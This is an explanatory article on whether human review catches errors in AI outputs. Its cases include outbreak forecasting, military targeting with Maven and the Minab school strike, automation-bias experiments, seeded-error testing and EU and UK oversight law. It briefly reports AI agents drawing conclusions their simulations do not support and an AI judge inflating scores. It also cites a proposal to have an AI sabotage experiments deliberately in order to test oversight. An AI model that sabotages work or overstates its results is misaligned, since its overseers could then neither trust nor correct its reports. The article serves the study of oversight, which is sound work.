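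Analyses supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often when the instructions openly encouraged a search for favourable results than when they described the hypothesis as implausible. The auditor rejected 57% of the analyses run with the strongest encouragement, compared with 23% of those run with neutral instructions. Reading the full record therefore exposes much, but not all, of this searching.

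Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible had only a modest effect in Bertran and colleagues' study, whereas a stated belief was enough to produce opposite conclusions in Miao and colleagues' experiment. The amount of searching may explain the difference. Bertran and colleagues set no quota, while Miao and colleagues required every agent to try 100 models and found that beliefs made almost no difference in the first round. Reviewers should therefore ask how many analyses the agent ran as well as what instructions it was given.

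Bertran and colleagues want analysts to disclose their exact prompts and report the spread of results from many versions of the analysis. Fixing an analysis plan in advance also makes it harder to pick a favourable result, but an urgent question may arrive before anyone has written a plan.

Running many versions doesn't protect against a mistake they all share. If most agents overlook the same gap in the data, the few that correct for it will look like outliers and have low m-values. The reviewer should therefore check the data before counting how many versions agree.

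### An outbreak forecast due in two hours

In this invented example, a group of hospitals has two hours to decide whether to cancel planned operations. It will cancel them if it expects more than 500 new infections a day in two weeks. An AI agent has analysed the daily case counts and reports that the outbreak peaked three days ago. Cases are actually doubling every five days, but the latest counts are incomplete because laboratories take several days to report all cases.

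| Day | True cases | Reported so far | Today's file | Yesterday's file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 days ago | 100 | 100% | 100 | 95 |
| 4 days ago | 115 | 95% | 109 | 98 |
| 3 days ago | 132 | 85% | 112 | 92 |
| 2 days ago | 152 | 70% | 106 | 68 |
| Yesterday | 174 | 45% | 78 | 35 |
| Today | 200 | 20% | 40 | – |

The agent correctly read that the counts in the file fall from 112 to 40. A model that continued the decline of the last three days would predict almost no cases in two weeks. Its margin of error would also be misleading if it treated 40 as a complete count. Ordinary random variation would then give a range of about 28 to 52, far below the true figure of 200.

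The reviewer can estimate the trend by hand from the days with complete data. The file shows 50 cases ten days ago and 100 five days ago, so cases doubled in five days. The date of the forecast is 19 days after the last complete count. If cases keep doubling at the same rate, the number of daily cases in 14 days will be

100 × 2^(19/5) ≈ 1,390

Correcting today's count gives the same answer. If laboratories have reported only 20% of today's cases, the true number is 40/0.2 = 200, and 200 × 2^(14/5) is about 1,390.

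This is a rough check and should not replace the forecast, because growth can slow as people become immune or avoid contact. The complete data also can't rule out a real peak within the last few days. But the calculation shows that the missing reports could reverse the decision. The reviewer can repeat it with other assumptions to see which ones matter.

| Assumption | Daily cases in 14 days | Cancel operations? |
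|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 5 days | 1,390 | Yes |
| Recent counts are complete | Almost none | No |
| Doubling every 4 days | 2,690 | Yes |
| Doubling every 7 days | 660 | Yes |
| 25% of today's cases reported, not 20% | 1,110 | Yes |

Treating the recent counts as complete is the only assumption in the table that changes the decision. The doubling time would change it only if it were longer than about eight days. The reviewer should therefore check for missing reports before examining the finer details of the model.

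| Time available | Checks, in order | What the reviewer can send |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | Compare today's file with yesterday's; leave out incomplete days; calculate the trend by hand | A warning that the peak is unproven and that cases were doubling every five days in the complete data |
| 30 minutes | Rerun the forecast with a correction for late reports; check for changes in testing; compare with hospital admissions | A corrected forecast with a rough range |
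| 120 minutes | Test the method on earlier data; run several versions; ask a colleague to check the model; correct the wording | A range of forecasts, with the assumptions that affect it most |

Each row includes the checks in the rows above it. Comparing the two files takes about a minute. Yesterday's file has 35 cases for a day that has 78 in today's file, so reports are still arriving. Its peak is also one day earlier than the peak in today's file. A real peak would stay on the same date, while one caused by late reports moves later each day.

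With half an hour, the reviewer can ask the agent for a corrected forecast and check other explanations while it runs. If clinics have doubled their testing, some of the rise in cases may come from finding infections they would previously have missed. Hospital admissions depend less on testing, though they lag behind infections. The correction for late reports also adds uncertainty. Even if the 20% figure is exactly right, random variation means today's true count could be between about 140 and 260.

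In two hours, the reviewer can test the method on past data. The reviewer gives the agent the data file as it stood two weeks ago and compares the resulting forecast with what happened. Today's data for the same dates would make the test too easy, because it includes reports that arrived later. The agent can also run versions with different growth periods, models and corrections for late reports. In Miao and colleagues' experiment, each agent's set of 100 models took roughly 15 minutes, so there is time for several runs if they start early. The reviewer should keep the last ten minutes for wording the message, which should give the date of the last complete data.

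### Agents that build epidemic models

An agent designed for epidemic modelling would prevent some mistakes but could still miss the late reports. The agent that Gozzi and colleagues tested writes its settings into a short file, and software checks them against a list of permitted values before any simulation starts. This catches errors such as an impossible recovery rate or two conflicting settings. But 40 is a valid number of cases, so such a check would not reveal that 160 more are missing.

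Gozzi and colleagues compared agents with and without this framework in 50 sessions on five tasks. The framework usually reduced the cost, and it cut time and cost by almost half on a task that involved fitting a model to data and projecting it forward. On a comparison of 18 school-closure dates, it raised the cost by 81% because it saved a separate record of every simulation. Those records would help a reviewer repeat a single result. The study measured time, cost and output, but did not score the answers for correctness. Gozzi and colleagues call for a shared set of tasks that would do so.

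EpiAgent checks more of the model itself. It rejects diagrams with impossible steps, such as deaths among people who were never infected, and simulations in which the number of infected people falls below zero. Datta and colleagues tested it on past COVID-19 data, and its projections responded sensibly to different assumptions. For example, it projected fewer infections with more vaccination. However, EpiAgent relies on AI models for many of these checks, and they may miss some of the same problems as the models that built the simulation.

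*EpidemIQs* found that an AI judge can score reports much higher than people do. Human experts gave the reports from its team of agents an average of 7.98 out of 10, while the AI judge gave them 9.04. For a single agent using GPT-4.1, the human average was 5.06, but the AI judge's averages for each question ranged from 7.3 to 8.4. The human reviewers inspected the code and simulation data as well as the reports, and found conclusions that the simulations did not support. All five questions were theoretical, so the scores don't measure how well the system would forecast a real outbreak.

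*EpiPlanAgent* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested an AI agent that writes outbreak response plans. In a trial with 25 public health and emergency professionals and 16 invented scenarios, the agent reduced the average time to produce a plan from 24.5 minutes to 1.5. Its plans included 82.4% of the actions that national guidelines require, compared with 68.7% for plans written by hand. A reviewer would still need extra time to find the missing actions, which are easy to overlook in a plan that otherwise looks complete, much as the business users tended to overlook what the AI had left out of its analyses.

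## Approving targets in war

An officer who approves an air strike can't undo it, while a forecaster can correct an outbreak forecast the next day with new data. Both depend on records that may be out of date.

### What Maven does and where people decide

The US military's main AI system for targeting is the Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, the system combines drone video, satellite images, radar, intercepted signals and documents on a single map. US Central Command (CENTCOM), which led the 2026 campaign against Iran, was already drawing on 179 data sources in 2024. Computer vision models put a yellow box around each possible target, and people can confirm or correct the label. A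 user can then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the strike and watch the result.

At the start of the war, Maven also used Anthropic's language model Claude. Accounts conflict on Claude's role. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* describes it as an interface that helps people use the rest of Maven and does not itself recommend targets. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* reports that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day.

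People make decisions at several stages. As Defense One describes the process, intelligence staff build a database of possible targets and a list of places that forces must not strike, such as schools. Specialists match targets with weapons, a lawyer advises the commander on the consequences, and other staff turn the result into a war plan and then into orders. US policy requires people to select every target. Reviewers normally look over the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike, according to *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026).

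### A thousand targets in a day

CSIS reports that the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, ten times as many as was possible before the system existed. *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026) cites CSIS as saying that the pace settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that the White House counted more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days, an average of about 340 a day.

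The table shows how many hours of work it takes for one person to review each target.

| Time per target | 1,000 targets | 500 targets | 300 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 minutes | 333 hours | 167 hours | 100 hours |
| 5 minutes | 83 hours | 42 hours | 25 hours |
| 20 seconds | 5.6 hours | 2.8 hours | 1.7 hours |

Reviewing 1,000 targets for 20 minutes each would occupy 28 people for a 12-hour shift, while one person spending 20 seconds on each could approve them all in half a shift. If an analyst, a lawyer and a commander each need 20 minutes per target, the review would take 1,000 hours of work.

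CSIS cites an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of an Iraq war targeting cell with more than 2,000 staff. If 20 people did nothing but review targets for 12 hours, they could spend about 14 minutes on each of 1,000 targets, but they would also have other work, such as choosing weapons.

The military had compiled many of its targets over years, so reviewers could have checked them long before the war. The arithmetic therefore doesn't show that anyone rushed the first day's targets. Targets that emerge during a campaign leave less time for review, and if reviewers can't keep up with the strikes, a queue of unreviewed targets will form.

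In April 2024, +972 Magazine reported that Israeli officers in Gaza sometimes spent about 20 seconds on each person whom an AI system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant. Harding repeats the figure in *AI at war in Iran* and quotes a researcher who says Lavender was wrong in 10% of cases. But a footnote in *What is Human in Judgment?*, citing a December 2024 Washington Post report, calls the accounts of seconds-long decisions likely incorrect and points instead to the level of confidence that Israeli commanders accepted. An analyst whom Harding interviewed expected American reviewers to take longer than 20 seconds.

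If 10% of 1,000 recommendations were wrong, the reviewers would have 100 errors to find. With the five-minute mean search time from the earlier example, they would find about 6 of them if they spent 20 seconds on each target, and about 98 if they spent 20 minutes. This assumes that they could detect every error from the evidence they had.

### The school in Minab

On February 28, 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Iranian state media said 168 children and 14 adults died, according to CNN's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (2026). The Decoder gives an estimate of 120 children.

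The school building had once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Just Security reports that it was fenced off from the base at some point between 2013 and 2016. It gained three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls, and the school had had an online presence for years. But the US Defense Intelligence Agency still labelled the building as part of the base, and CENTCOM officers reportedly used that label to prepare the strike without checking it against current images.

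By March 11, a preliminary Pentagon investigation pointed to an American strike and a probable intelligence error, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Later reports describe two missed warnings. An American analyst noticed the changes to the site in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main military intelligence database, according to *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a summary by the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV of an American news report of September 19. The databases also carried warnings that intelligence on potential targets in Iran was badly out of date. Two sources told CNN, in a report carried by Egypt Independent, that senior commanders bypassed these warnings for "expediency" in the rush to provide targets.

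The official findings have been slow to emerge. CENTCOM received the results of the Pentagon's investigation in April, but by early July nobody had ordered the detailed intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. CNN's sources said CENTCOM let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews, although commanders still launching strikes could have used it to avoid similar mistakes. A US official replied that the investigation was meant to replace the usual review, and that CENTCOM needed more time because the failures went back years.

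In a July letter, the Office of Senator Kaine (2026) asked the Pentagon what happens when an analyst raises a concern about a target and why the school stayed on the list. In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections.

AI's role in the strike remains unclear. Albergotti's sources blame people. The base was a fixed target that had probably been on a list for years, whereas the military mostly uses AI to find unknown or moving targets. The sources argue that AI might have prevented the strike by comparing old and new images or searching the internet. Klare reports that officials told the New York Times in March that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But according to CCTV's summary, investigators later listed over-reliance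 on AI among the causes. Some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it.

These accounts are compatible. Even if Maven never proposed the school as a target, staff may have taken the absence of a warning as a sign that the record was sound. That would be an error of omission, a form of automation bias. The published accounts do not establish whether Maven proposed or ranked the target, or whether anyone asked for a computer comparison of old and new images.

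### Why more time would not have been enough

A reviewer who compares an AI system's output with the records it came from can catch a mistyped coordinate or a misread entry. If the records themselves are wrong, the output will still match them, and extending the review from 20 seconds to 20 minutes will not reveal the error. Nor will adding a second reviewer or a lawyer who has the same file.

New evidence can be more useful to reviewers than extra time. In a hypothetical set of 1,000 targets, 10 rest on an outdated record. Reviewers who reread each file for 20 minutes would spend 333 hours and find none of the 10. If they instead spent five minutes on a recent image of each site, and such images revealed 80% of changes, they would find 8 of them in 83 hours.

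The evidence a reviewer uses to check a target has to be independent of the AI's inputs. An AI-written summary of the same file is not independent, and neither is a database that copied its label from one the AI used. The reviewer therefore needs to know where each piece of evidence came from and when somebody last checked it.

In the usual procedure, as Albergotti describes it, reviewers who noticed something odd would send the target for a computer comparison of satellite images. Reviewers with only an outdated record had little reason to notice anything odd, so the comparison that could have found the error was unlikely to be requested. It would be safer to require a recent image whenever a record passes a certain age. A warning about old intelligence would have given a commander a reason to hold the target back until somebody looked, even though it would not have shown that the building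 was a school.

The harm from the resulting delay depends on the target. A mobile missile launcher may fire or move within minutes. A strike on a building that has been on a list for years can usually wait for a new image, although the attacker may lose the element of surprise by leaving it out of the first wave.

### Speed and judgement

Admiral Brad Cooper, who commands CENTCOM, says that AI tools do in seconds work that took hours or days, and let leaders decide faster than the enemy can react. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) also quotes his assurance that "Humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". Klare reports that officials value the speed because it stops Iran from rebuilding its combat power. More than 1,500 of the targets in the White House's count were air defences. These can shoot at aircraft until they are destroyed,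 so slower approval can also lead to deaths.

Targeting can get faster without analysts giving each target less thought. In an interview quoted by CSIS, Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said that analysts used to spend 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. If software did all the gathering, an analyst could handle about 33 times as many targets and still analyse each for as long as before. The figures are rough, and a person who collects data by hand may notice that two sources disagree, but the calculation shows that a high number of targets does not by itself prove that review was superficial.

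Critics doubt that commanders will use the saved time for checking. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House told Harding that approval "could end up just being a mere formality" because people rely on the machine's output. Defense One argues that the Minab strike shows that Maven processes targets faster than people can validate them. Lawfare puts more weight on bad data and weak institutions, and warns that AI spreads the resulting errors faster and on a larger scale.

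A person who makes every final decision can still approve targets with little scrutiny, so Cooper's assurance doesn't address this criticism. But the pace alone doesn't show that the reviewers caught nothing. To judge how well the review worked, outsiders would need to know how many targets the reviewers rejected, how many of those rejections were right, and how many faulty targets they approved.

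Past accidents show that people can trust a military system too much or too little. In 2003, an error in the automated tracking and identification systems of Patriot missile batteries contributed to two accidents that killed three people. In 1988, according to *What is Human in Judgment?*, the combat system on the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the airliner down.

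### Experiments with aircraft identification

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested how people respond to AI advice in a military task. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to decide whether aircraft belonged to their own side or an enemy. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft, with seven or ten seconds for each. After most answers, participants received advice they believed came from an AI system or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

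In the main result, the estimated chance of changing an answer after AI advice was 20% among people with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% among those with a moderate background, and 16% among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people most prone to automation bias.

The curve is only indirect evidence of bias, because it includes changes after both right and wrong advice. Participants also got only 53% of the practice questions right, hardly better than guessing between two options, so they had good reason to consider advice.

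*What is Human in Judgment?* repeated the experiment in 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education from the first study. On the easier questions, when the AI's advice was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the comparison group. These estimates adjust for practice scores, which were much higher among cadets. Training may explain the difference, but the study can't confirm this.

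Both groups did not follow correct advice in about 45% of trials, which the study interprets as distrust of the algorithm. This probably overstates the distrust, because the cadets' results seem to include people whose first answer already agreed with the advice. Those results cover 516 trials, close to the 524 expected if every easier question with AI advice were counted.

The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when told their adviser had been extensively tested. That is sensible if the tests resemble the task, but a well-tested system can still draw on an old database. The experiment couldn't measure errors of omission, because participants could revise an answer only after receiving advice. It therefore reveals little about the kind of reliance reported at CENTCOM, where staff expected a warning and did not get one.

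## Telling a working review from a rubber stamp

A working review and a rubber stamp produce the same approval in a log, so the entry doesn't show whether the reviewer could have caught an error. To find out which kind of review it has, an organisation can look at the conditions its reviewers work under and test how many errors they catch.

The conditions are easier to check, and the absence of just one can turn a review into a rubber stamp. But meeting them all doesn't guarantee that the review works. In the Pakistani trial, many physicians followed wrong advice even though they had training, time and the freedom to ignore it.

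### What a reviewer needs

| Condition | Signs that it is missing |
|---|---|
| Time to check | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the outputs |
| Skill to judge | Reviewers can't describe what an error would look like, or ask the AI when somebody questions its output |
| Evidence beyond the AI's own account | Reviewers rarely open the original data, and catch contradictions but not falsehoods that fit together |
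| Authority to refuse | Refused outputs go ahead anyway, or reviewers write down their doubts and then approve |
| No penalty for refusing | Refusals become rare near deadlines, or authors take their work to a more lenient reviewer |

Hindi (2025), in *Green*, quotes Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, as saying that overseers are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Comparing busy days with quiet ones is a simple way to detect whether this pressure affects reviews. If a team spends eight minutes on each output when the queue is short and two when it is long, its workload is determining how thoroughly it reviews.

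A manager can check whether reviewers look beyond the AI's answer, summaries and tests by picking ten recent approvals and asking what else each reviewer opened. Officers reportedly prepared the Minab strike from an old database label, and they would have had no good answer to that question.

Formal authority to refuse an output is worth little if reviewers suffer for using it. Suppose a reviewer who wrongly refuses an output faces an angry manager and a day of explanations, while nobody traces an escaped error back to the person who approved it. If a wrong refusal is four times as bad for the reviewer as an escaped error, it makes sense for them to refuse only when they are at least 80% sure the output is faulty. If an escaped error is 20 times as harmful to the organisation as a wrong refusal, the organisation would want them to refuse at about 5%. A reviewer whose suspicion falls between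 those two figures approves an output that the organisation would want refused.

### What the usual figures can prove

A review step's rejection rate does not show whether the review works, though organisations often judge by it because a step that never rejects anything looks suspicious. Suppose that 2% of outputs are faulty, and that a careful reviewer catches 90% of these and wrongly rejects 1% of the rest, for an overall rejection rate of 2.8%. Someone who rejects outputs at random could have the same rate but would catch only about 2.8% of the faulty ones.

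| Of 1,000 outputs | Careful reviewer | Random rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Rejected in total | 28 | 28 |
| Faulty outputs caught | 18 | 1 |
| Sound outputs wrongly rejected | 10 | 27 |
| Faulty outputs approved | 2 | 19 |

If a manager responds to a low rejection rate by setting a minimum, reviewers can meet it without catching any more errors.

A reviewer's rejection rate limits the share of errors they can catch. If 5% of outputs are faulty and a reviewer rejects 2% of all outputs, they catch only 40% of the errors even if every rejection is right. Calculating this limit requires knowing the error rate from another source.

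A second expert could check a sample of the rejections. About two thirds of the careful reviewer's rejections would prove right, compared with one in fifty of the random reviewer's. But a reviewer who rejects only blatant errors would score even higher while missing every subtle one, so the expert must also sample the approvals. When errors are rare, that sample has to be large. If the expert checked 150 approved outputs, the chance of finding no errors would be about 73% for the careful reviewer and 5% for the random one. At 20 minutes each, the checks would take 50 hours.

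Time per item has a similar weakness. A reviewer who spends six minutes on each of 100 outputs has the same average as one who spends a minute on 90 of them and 51 minutes on each of the other ten. The second reviewer may be much better if those ten carry most of the risk, or much worse if they are just the longest. A very short time can prove that no real review took place, since nobody reads 3,000 lines of code in 40 seconds. But a long time is much weaker evidence that one did, because the reviewer may have left the window open while doing something else.

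The number of comments a reviewer leaves depends more on how they write than on what they catch. Two code reviewers might each leave 40 comments in a week, with one asking for clearer variable names and the other pointing out that a change would delete customers' records. A third might run every change, find no problems and write nothing. If a team counts comments, reviewers can also inflate the count by having an AI system write them.

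Counting only the changes that matter, such as a corrected figure that altered a decision, is better because it shows that the review had some effect, but it still doesn't give the catch rate. Suppose one team reviews 1,000 outputs with 100 errors and catches 30% of them, while another reviews 1,000 with 33 errors and catches 90%. Both make about 30 important corrections, but the first misses 70 errors and the second misses 3. As *Flow-by-Flow* points out, institutions respond to the errors they observe, and undetected errors don't appear in their figures.

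If two people review the same outputs separately, comparing the errors they find gives an estimate of how many both missed. Ecologists estimate wild animal populations in a similar way, by marking the animals they catch and counting how many turn up in a second catch. Suppose one reviewer finds 12 errors and the other finds 10, and 8 of these are the same. The first reviewer found 8 of the second's 10, which suggests that the first finds about 80% of all errors. The total is then probably about 15 (12 divided by 0.8). Together they found 14, so they probably missed about one. This estimate is too low if both reviewers overlook the same kinds of error, which is likely when they have had the same training and read the same AI summary.

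### Planting known errors

*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (Langer, Lazar and Baum, 2025) compares two ways to check human oversight. An auditor can use a checklist to confirm, for example, that there is a stop button and that reviewers have been told about automation bias. This is cheap, but the auditor has to assume that the oversight works. Alternatively, researchers can observe people at work and record whether they notice faulty outputs and override them correctly. This takes time and expertise, and the results may not apply elsewhere. Langer and colleagues suggest combining the two, with tests where a checklist is inconclusive.

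Seeded errors can be used to test a reviewer during ordinary work. Someone plants known mistakes among the outputs and counts how many the reviewer catches. The reviewer should also receive outputs known to be sound, because someone who rejects everything would catch every planted error.

The best material comes from real mistakes the AI system made earlier, including some that reviewers caught and some they missed. A set of only missed mistakes would be unusually hard. If there aren't enough real mistakes, the planner should introduce one early in the analysis and let the AI system continue from there. In the outbreak example, this would mean removing the correction for late reports and having the AI system write a new forecast. If the planner instead changes a number in the finished report, that number may no longer match the chart, and the reviewer can catch the mismatch without understanding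 the forecast.

The organisation also has to make sure nobody acts on a planted error the reviewer approves. Someone other than the reviewer should keep the list of planted errors, and the software should replace each planted output with the sound version after the review. Planted errors don't belong in a live queue when every minute of delay does harm. It is safer to replay a past case as a drill, with the original time limit and only the evidence available then.

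A few planted errors can expose a rubber stamp, but measuring a good reviewer's catch rate accurately takes many. The table gives the range of true catch rates compatible with each result at 95% confidence.

| Errors planted | Errors caught | True catch rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0–52% |
| 20 | 18 | 68–99% |
| 50 | 45 | 78–97% |
| 100 | 90 | 82–95% |
| 200 | 180 | 85–94% |

A reviewer who catches 18 of 20 planted errors may be missing almost a third of errors or hardly any. If one of the 20 outputs they review each day contains a planted error, reaching 100 of them takes about five months. Five reviewers together would take one month, but a team catch rate of 76% could mean that four people catch 95% of the errors and the fifth catches none.

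Even a large test can overstate a reviewer's skill, because the planner can plant only the kinds of error they have thought of. Suppose a reviewer catches 95% of wrong figures but only 30% of cases where data are missing. If 80% of the planted errors are wrong figures and the rest are missing data, the test gives a catch rate of 82%. But if only 30% of the AI's real errors are wrong figures, the actual catch rate is about 50%. The organisation should therefore report a separate rate for each kind of error and weight the results by how common each kind is in practice.

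Planting errors also makes errors more common, and people miss fewer targets when targets are more common. If 1% of the real outputs are faulty and planted errors raise the share to 6%, reviewers may catch a larger share of them than they would in a normal week. They may also work harder if they suspect a test. It therefore makes sense to plant errors sparingly over a long period. It also makes sense to repeat the test after a major update to the AI system.

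Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, describe a related proposal by Chan and colleagues for companies that use AI to develop AI. A company would instruct an AI system to sabotage an experiment, then check whether the company's oversight caught the attempt. Unlike accidental errors, this would test whether the oversight can catch deliberate deception. However, Bodkin and colleagues note that the proposal focuses on automated oversight and doesn't test what the people involved understand.

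### Asking people to explain what they approved

Bodkin and colleagues propose to test reviewers' understanding directly. They argue that approval without comprehension is meaningless, and that AI may produce too much for reviewers to check long before it produces anything too difficult for them to understand.

To see how review is changing, researchers examined public code from 224 organisations that develop AI, comparing early 2024 with the period from October 2025 to June 2026. By the end, they could trace AI use in 17% of pull requests, which is a minimum because many tools leave no trace. Regular contributors submitted more code than before, with a median increase of 183%.

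| Human review of merged pull requests | Early 2024 | By mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by someone other than the author, no detected AI use | Just under 80% | About 80% |
| Reviewed by someone other than the author, very high-volume accounts | About 50% | Below 30% |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, no detected AI use | 100 (index) | 46 |
| Comments per 1,000 lines, detected AI use | – | 36 |

The index compares both comment rates with the early 2024 rate for ordinary pull requests. The high-volume accounts each merged at least 300 pull requests in one quarter, and Bodkin and colleagues did not determine how much of that code AI had written. Pull requests with detected AI use typically had a review rate about 8 percentage points lower than the others, but this gap disappeared when projects were weighted by their number of active contributors.

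Most code therefore still gets a human review, but with fewer comments for its length. Bodkin and colleagues see this as a sign of reduced attention, but reviewers could also be writing about as many comments as before and spreading them over more code. Regular contributors with detected AI use submitted about three times as much code as in early 2024, and three times the code at 36% of the comment rate gives roughly the same number of comments. The line counts also include automatically generated files, which few people would comment on anyway. The figures are a good reason to investigate, but they don't show that reviewers catch a smaller share of errors.

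In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of work, such as a new training method or an experiment, and study its code and records. Then, at short notice, they meet with the people responsible for up to 90 minutes and question them as in an oral exam. Those people can use software to find and display their work, but they can't have AI answer for them. At least one of them must adequately answer each important question about the design, the code and the process. They don't have to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since the field as a whole doesn't know.

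The work passes, passes with conditions, or fails. After a failure, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until its staff understand it. The responsible unit can lose its right to release anything after repeated failures.

Bodkin and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented case. A team has built software that scores AI training runs and automatically promotes the best one for other teams to use. Somebody has reviewed every pull request, and all the tests pass. The team leader explains the design well and says that the software leaves out any run that stops early. An auditor asks to see where this happens. A colleague opens the code and finds that it replaces missing scores with the median of the completed runs, so an unfinished run could win. Nobody knows whether one already has, and the work fails the audit.

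In a second invented case, an engineer got an odd result, ran the test again and reported only the second run. The engineer can't justify excluding the first result, but recorded the decision and understands what remains uncertain. This work passes, with advice to analyse errors more rigorously. A pass therefore means people understand what they did, even if their judgement was poor. A reviewer might explain an analysis fluently and still have missed its error, so comprehension audits can't replace seeded errors.

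The number of audits needed to find a failure depends on how common failures are. If a quarter of all work would fail, 17 randomly chosen audits have a 99% chance of including at least one failure. If a twentieth would fail, it takes 90 audits to reach the same chance. Finding a failure doesn't establish how common failures are, though. One failure in 17 audits is compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 29%.

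No company has tried the method yet. Bodkin and colleagues estimate that a pilot with 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of auditors' time (45 hours per audit) and 150 hours from the company's staff. The method could therefore serve as a periodic check on a team, but it is far too slow for an output needed today. A manager could apply the central idea with little effort by choosing one of yesterday's approvals and asking the reviewer two or three follow-up questions, with the AI switched off.

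### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act sets the most detailed general requirements for human oversight. Its Article 14 covers "high-risk" systems, which include many used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people in charge must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it, and "remain aware" of their tendency to rely on it too much. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, at least two competent people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities.

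These rules don't apply yet. The EU postponed them through an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which took effect on July 27, 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, the article will apply from December 2, 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring systems, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules.

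One reason for the postponement was a lack of technical standards. A company that follows an official standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) reports that the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published one standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Langer and colleagues warn that without concrete standards, almost any form of oversight could count as compliant, especially if a company justifies it only afterwards.

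Article 14 doesn't set a minimum time per case or a minimum catch rate. Another article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, which covers several of the conditions above. The duty on automation bias is weaker because it concerns awareness, which doesn't necessarily change what people do. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act concentrates on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of the bias. The Act excludes systems used solely for military purposes, so it sets no standard for approving targets.

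EU data protection law already gives people the right, with some exceptions, not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly serious effects. A company might try to avoid this rule by having an employee sign each decision. On December 7, 2023, the EU Court of Justice ruled on a case in which a bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a score from the German credit agency SCHUFA. The court held that producing such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. An employee's signature at the bank therefore doesn't necessarily take the process outside the rule.

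Under the UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, a decision is solely automated if it has no "meaningful human involvement". The Act allows more such decisions than before, with safeguards such as the right to contest them. In 2020 guidance on meaningful involvement, the Information Commissioner's Office, the country's data protection regulator, said reviewers must have the authority and competence to go against a recommendation, and must weigh it alongside other factors. Under that guidance, if reviewers routinely agree with the system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, their decisions may count as solely automated.

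The second half of that test is essential because frequent agreement alone proves little. The careful reviewer in the earlier example agreed with the AI on 97.2% of outputs and still caught nine in ten of its errors. To show that reviewers genuinely assessed the outputs, an organisation would need a record of the evidence each reviewer consulted, or results from tests with planted errors.

### The case against relying on reviewers

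*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) surveys 41 such policies and argues that they can do harm even when everyone follows them. The policies assume that people can spot and correct an algorithm's mistakes, but most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably. Green concludes that the policies legitimise flawed systems. An agency can answer objections to a system by pointing to the person who checks it, without fixing the system or showing that the checks work.

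In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a commercial risk score when sentencing offenders, although the company kept its method secret. One of the court's reasons was that judges could disagree with the score. That argument depends on judges being able to recognise when a score is wrong.

The reviewer may also take the blame. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, compares the person in an automated system to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. A "moral crumple zone" instead protects the technology's reputation at the expense of the nearest human operator, who had only limited control over what happened.

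Elish's main examples include the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level, and the instrument operators relied on wrongly showed there was plenty. They shut off the emergency pumps, which made the accident much worse. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on human error in a front-page headline. But managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe, and designers had built a control room that misled operators. A reviewer who approves a faulty AI analysis after seeing only the AI's summary is in a similar position.

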